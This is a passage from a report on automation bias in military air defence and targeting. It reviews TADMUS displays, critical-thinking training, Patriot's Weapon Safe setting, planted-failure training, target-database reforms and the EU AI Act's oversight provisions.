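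After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that experienced officers working through demanding scenarios on existing equipment mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and sometimes kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of later information. Each error resembles one of the explanations for the shootdown.

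*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes an additional display that the programme built for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. One part plots an aircraft's altitude and range over time, so that officers can see a climb without comparing numbers from memory. Another, the "basis for assessment", lists the evidence for and against the current reading of a track, and the assumptions needed to accept that reading. For Flight 655, the evidence against "hostile fighter" might have included the steady climb and the air corridor. To keep believing that the aircraft was attacking, an officer would have had to accept that a fighter might climb as it closed in.

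These parts mainly help officers give weight to contrary information, and also reveal some of it. A third part shows each planned response, such as a radio warning, as a bar marking the earliest and latest range at which it would work. The bars show an officer how long it is safe to wait.

Eight teams of experienced officers tested an early version of the display. Each team played two scenarios with the display and two without it, for 32 runs in all. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the contacts that independent experts considered critical, both early and midway through a scenario, but teams without it had caught up by late in the scenario. Teams with the display were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less effort asking one another to clarify the situation.

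The test by Morrison and colleagues is good evidence that better displays help officers understand a situation sooner, but it is weaker evidence about revision because it did not count how often a team withdrew a wrong label. The researchers also lacked the resources to test each part of the display separately, so the altitude plots may have produced most of the benefit. Officers looked most often at the parts designed for a quick view, but they said the evidence lists helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read.

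Later Navy research gives some reason to doubt that lists of contrary evidence help people revise. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher report on studies of air defence personnel with an average of three and a half years' experience at sea. The personnel judged an aircraft by comparing it with what they expected of a type, such as an airliner, and usually consulted between 6 and 13 cues. When a cue did not fit, they might raise or lower the threat rating, but there was no evidence that they switched to a different type. They offered an explanation for about 36 percent of the unexpected data. Given a list of contrary evidence, such people might explain away the items on it instead of reconsidering the type.

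The list's assumptions section may be the best protection, because it shows how much explaining an interpretation requires. Hutchins and colleagues also cite an earlier study of Army intelligence analysts, in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions reduced confirmation bias. Liebhaber and Feher recommend showing how a threat rating has changed over time, and using words such as "high" and "medium" because officers felt numbers implied false precision.

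Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that learning the display took about 45 minutes. Reading it takes seconds, but a team recovers some of that time by talking less. The lists are only as reliable as their data. Aboard the Gettysburg, the display would have listed a missing IFF reply as evidence that the jets were hostile, unless it had also shown that IFF was failing.

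### Trends in the system's confidence

Software can also display a confidence level for each recommendation and show whether that level is rising or falling. An overall reliability figure for the system, such as 90 percent, does not help an operator decide whether the next recommendation is wrong.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 instructor pilots in a moving simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches.

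Pilots with the updated measure had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is one of the few experiments in which people changed an action they had already begun, so it is more directly relevant to revision than the TADMUS results are. The measure works mainly by helping people weigh the advice correctly, and reading it takes only a glance.

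The result will transfer best to tasks in which an action has visible effects and the person can still undo it. A pilot who chose the wrong response could see or feel that the aircraft was not recovering, but an air defence crew gets no comparable feedback between launch and impact. Still, a confidence trend might have given the battery that shot down the Tornado a reason to wait, since the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

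Confidence figures could do harm when they measure something other than what the commander needs to know. Image-recognition software might correctly report 99 percent confidence that a building stands at the recorded coordinates, but that figure would not show whether the building was still a barracks. For target records, the age of the latest evidence is probably more useful to display.

### Testing one's own story

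Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman, researchers at a company called Cognitive Technologies, took a different approach and trained officers to question their own explanation of events. They began with interviews in which naval officers described real encounters with unidentified ships and aircraft. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, set out the method, which they call STEP:

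1. **Story:** assume that the assessment is right, and work out what should have happened already, what should be happening now and what should come next.
2. **Test:** compare the story with the observations, and try to explain whatever does not fit.
3. **Evaluate:** judge how far-fetched those explanations are. If they are too strained, build a story around a different assessment.
4. **Plan:** prepare for the possibility that the best story is wrong.

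In one of the incidents, an aircraft appeared close to an American ship in the Gulf of Sidra, flew towards it, did not respond to a radio warning and then began to circle. The tactical action officer thought it was hostile, but to explain the circling he had to suppose that its radar had broken. The captain considered another explanation, that a friendly pilot with a broken radio was very badly flying the triangular pattern that identifies a returning aircraft. This explanation also required broken equipment, and bad flying too, but it seemed more plausible than an attacker with a broken radar circling in plain view. The captain held fire but kept his weapons ready, and the aircraft turned out to be friendly.

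A technique called the crystal ball helps officers find alternatives to their conclusions. An instructor asks them to imagine that an infallible source has told them their conclusion is wrong, and to explain how the evidence could still look as it does. The instructor then rules out that explanation and asks for another. After about 30 minutes of practice, officers began to think of exceptions without prompting.

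The training also covers when to stop thinking. Officers learn to keep thinking only if the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious and the situation is unusual. Otherwise, they act immediately. Experienced officers often found that they had more time than the enemy's maximum weapon range suggested, because they considered the range at which that enemy had fired in the past. The method mainly helps officers give weight to contrary evidence, but it can also help them see that they have more time than they thought.

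Cohen and Freeman's team tested the training on two groups of officers, who answered questions during pauses in a simulation. In the first test, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training and 20 others had an unrelated session. The trained officers showed gains on every skill, though only some of the gains were statistically significant. In the second, 35 officers trained for about four hours and improved significantly on every skill, including finding conflicting evidence and generating alternative assessments. The second test had no comparison group, so practice with the questions may account for part of the gain.

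An Army version of the training gave more mixed results, but they are more relevant to revision. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) compared 29 officers who had 90 minutes of training with eight who had none. The trained officers did not produce significantly more arguments, or arguments of better overall quality, but fewer of their statements were irrelevant. The training countered a tendency to abandon an assessment too readily on some problems and to hold on too long on others, without making officers less confident in general. Few other measures have shown any sign of correcting both tendencies.

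All these officers answered questions on paper. In the naval tests, they could not manoeuvre the ship or fire, and the questions asked for conflicting evidence. The results show that trained officers can find reasons to doubt an assessment when asked, but not that a tired officer would remember to look for them during an attack.

The method could also backfire if officers learned the second step without the third. The second step teaches people to explain away whatever does not fit, which the personnel in Liebhaber and Feher's studies already did without training. The third step guards against this by having officers add up the assumptions they have had to make. An exercise that rewards ingenious explanations and rushes the evaluation might leave officers more attached to their first judgement than before.

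The crystal ball technique takes a few minutes, which is reasonable for an intelligence staff but too long for Patriot's 15-second veto window. Air defence crews would have to list in advance the ways a track that looks like a missile could turn out to be something else.

Navy researchers later planned to test the display and training together. According to Johnston and colleagues, the full set of TADMUS courses would have taken about 12 and a half hours, so they cut the training to five and a half hours. They planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. This comparison would show whether the two work together, but not how much each contributes.

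### What the Army changed on Patriot

The Army's changes to Patriot after 2003 show that a technical measure can succeed while the training meant to go with it stalls. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes five years of follow-up work.

The technical measure was a new setting, Weapon Safe, which requires the crew to consent explicitly to each engagement. Some units had already put their launchers on standby to get a second look before firing, but the loss of the F/A-18 had shown that standby was a poor substitute. Weapon Safe provides the second look without the drawback of standby. It gives the crew time and a means to stop, because the missile no longer launches if they hesitate. It also adds one action to each engagement, which is a small burden for a single track but could become a serious one in a mass raid.

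Consent adds little if the crew approves whatever the system recommends, so Hawley's team also tried to change the training. An earlier report, by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, had compared how long people prepared for similar work:

| Role | Preparation before full qualification |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | about 8 months |
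| US Patriot enlisted operator | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | at least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months |

More than half of the classroom course for the American enlisted operators covered maintenance. Israeli crews trained only on fighting the air battle and were automatically taken off alert duty if they failed a periodic examination. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that 31 months is the right length of training, and they offer no evidence that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. But they cite research suggesting that even an entry-level expert needs about 5,000 hours of practice, too many to fit into eight months.

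The team then worked with the Army's air defence school to build a demonstration course around deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat difficult parts of a task under an expert who corrects them. Soldiers from a working Patriot unit took part. Hawley reports that the training worked well and that the soldiers received it well, but his article gives no scores. An independent test would also have been more convincing, because his team had designed the course.

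The Army made the stand-alone trainers available to units but did little to reorganise instruction around deliberate practice, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. Its personnel system also kept moving soldiers to new posts before they had become skilled. After a later operational test, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester wrote that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

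Hawley's explanation is plausible, though he is defending his own recommendations. An army can buy a simulator in a single budget year. Keeping the same people in a crew for three years would do the most to help crews weigh contrary evidence, but it was also the hardest reform to carry out because it disrupts promotions and postings across the whole branch.

### Practice with planted failures

Making the software fail on purpose during training lets operators discover an error they would otherwise first encounter in combat. The best evidence for this comes from Manzey and colleagues, who found that a single failure at the start of a session greatly reduced later errors. This training helps people give weight to evidence against the software and adds no delay in combat.

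The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot training include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agree, but argue that replaying the faults of 2003 is not enough, because crews soon learn to recognise a familiar fault and respond by drill, and the next war will bring different faults. Trainers therefore need to vary the faults and teach crews what kinds of situation tend to confuse the system, so that operators can judge when to doubt it and when to rely on it.

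The same idea could work for target analysts. If one record in 500 is wrong and an analyst reviews 20 a day, the analyst will see a wrong record about once every 25 working days, and may never learn that it was wrong. If trainers added one false record for every 50 real ones, the analyst would see a false one every two or three days and promptly learn whether they had caught it, with about 2 percent more work. Somebody would have to make certain that no planted record reached a real strike list, which is a good reason to run the exercise on a separate copy of the system.

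Too many planted failures would lead operators to distrust good advice. Supervisors would need to count how often operators reject good advice as well as how often they miss errors, and plant fewer failures if those rejections rose.

### Target records that people can revise

In the Minab case, the note where an analyst could have found answers was stored in an unconnected system, so training the analyst to ask better questions would not have been enough. Several changes to target databases could address failures like this, but none seems to have been tested with a targeting staff in a published trial.

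| Proposal | How it would help revision | Experience so far | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expiry date on each classification | Sends old judgements back to an analyst | Proposed only | Hours per record, mostly before a crisis |
| Doubts that travel with the record | Brings contrary information to the approving officer | Proposed only; the TADMUS evidence lists are a distant relative | Seconds or minutes to read |
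| Linked databases | Brings together information that different agencies hold | Proposed; the US replacement database is years late | Little per target, but years to build |
| A mandatory check when data are old | Forces a second look before the commitment point | US forces have target vetting, but it is optional | Hours per target |
| A named person who can halt an action | Gives someone's doubt a means to stop the attack | Forces use such rules, but without controlled tests | Seconds to minutes |

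Giving each database entry an expiry date would spread the work of checking over years instead of leaving it to the last weeks before a war. If a database held 10,000 entries and each expired after two years, analysts would have to renew about 20 per working day. At four hours each, the work would occupy ten people full time. The interval could be longer for a runway than for an office building in a town.

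How the database treats an expired entry matters more than the expiry date. If the entry stays on the strike list with a warning, commanders in a hurry can ignore the warning, as they reportedly did at Minab. If the entry drops off the list until somebody renews it, the building is protected even if nobody reviews the entry. Commanders would then be tempted to renew thousands of entries at once. To prevent this, the database could block each renewal until an analyst attached a newer image and wrote a sentence about what it showed.

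Any doubt should stay attached to the record in specific words, such as "possible school, separate entrance", rather than as a general caution like the one commanders reportedly received before Minab. Linking databases spreads errors as easily as corrections. If three systems copy one wrong label from each other, a reviewer may mistake the copies for three separate confirmations, so each label needs to include its original source and date.

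A mandatory check needs an exception for mobile targets, or commanders will ignore the rule altogether. The exception also needs limits, because a report that an enemy commander is visiting a fixed target could make that target urgent.

Giving a named person the power to halt an attack would address the divided responsibility at Minab and the silence on the Gettysburg's radio. That person needs a working channel to whoever controls the weapon, and an agreed phrase that can only mean "halt". Others may then leave it to that person to look for problems, so anyone should be able to raise a doubt, even if only one person rules on it. The Air Force's 2003 rule that Patriot batteries needed its permission to fire shows the harm in centralizing authority too far.

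### Warnings, accountability and explanations

Warning people about automation bias is the least expensive measure and one of the least effective. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference to the students in Skitka's experiment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives a less artificial example, involving drivers. Investigators found that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored multiple alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend Autopilot for repeated misuse. By April 2024, regulators had opened an investigation into the update.

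European law nevertheless makes awareness central. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not govern a targeting platform. Criticism of the act is still useful to armed forces whose own policies rely on similar wording.

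Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that providers may reduce this duty to a notice in the instructions. The Act also explicitly places the duty only on providers, although the organisation using the system controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload and time pressure. In a military setting, a contractor could supply a well-written warning and the command could still allow only 20 seconds per target.

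Enforcement is also difficult because it is rarely possible to prove from one wrong decision that bias caused it, and often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review working conditions, including time stamps that show how quickly people approved decisions. A military inspector could do the same with a targeting log. This would catch approvals made too quickly for a real check, but not cases in which people looked at the information without taking it in.

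Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards under the act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They also warn that measures against the bias could lead overseers to reject too much good advice. They suggest that the law may accept this so that humans keep making the decisions. Accepting it is easier to defend when overseers are reviewing a job application than when they are responding to an incoming missile.

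Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students missed fewer events that an automated aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice less often, when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues (1998) found no such effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. In a military staff, accountability may make officers less willing to overrule the software if they expect more blame for overruling it than for following it.

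Explanations from the software do not reliably help people revise their decisions either. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The TADMUS evidence lists differ because they also include evidence against the current interpretation. An officer persuaded by an explanation that gives only supporting reasons has learned little about whether the recommendation is right.

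### What a pause costs under attack

Every check during an engagement takes time the crew may need to defend itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ship has time to fire two interceptors at a missile, one after the other, and that each has a 70 percent chance of success. The missile gets through 9 percent of the time. If a ten-second check leaves time for only one interceptor, the missile gets through 30 percent of the time.

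Suppose that the check would save a friendly aircraft in eight cases out of ten. If the captain considers losing the aircraft and a hit on the ship equally bad, the check is worthwhile when the contact has more than about a 21 percent chance of being friendly. If a hit on the ship is ten times as bad, that chance has to be above about 72 percent. Nobody can work this out with a missile approaching, but the people who write the rules of engagement can do so beforehand. They might require a check while friendly jets are returning to the carrier and waive it when every aircraft is known to be on deck.

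The calculation also favours measures carried out in advance, such as telling the incoming watch that IFF is unreliable, because the crew does not lose an interceptor by using them.
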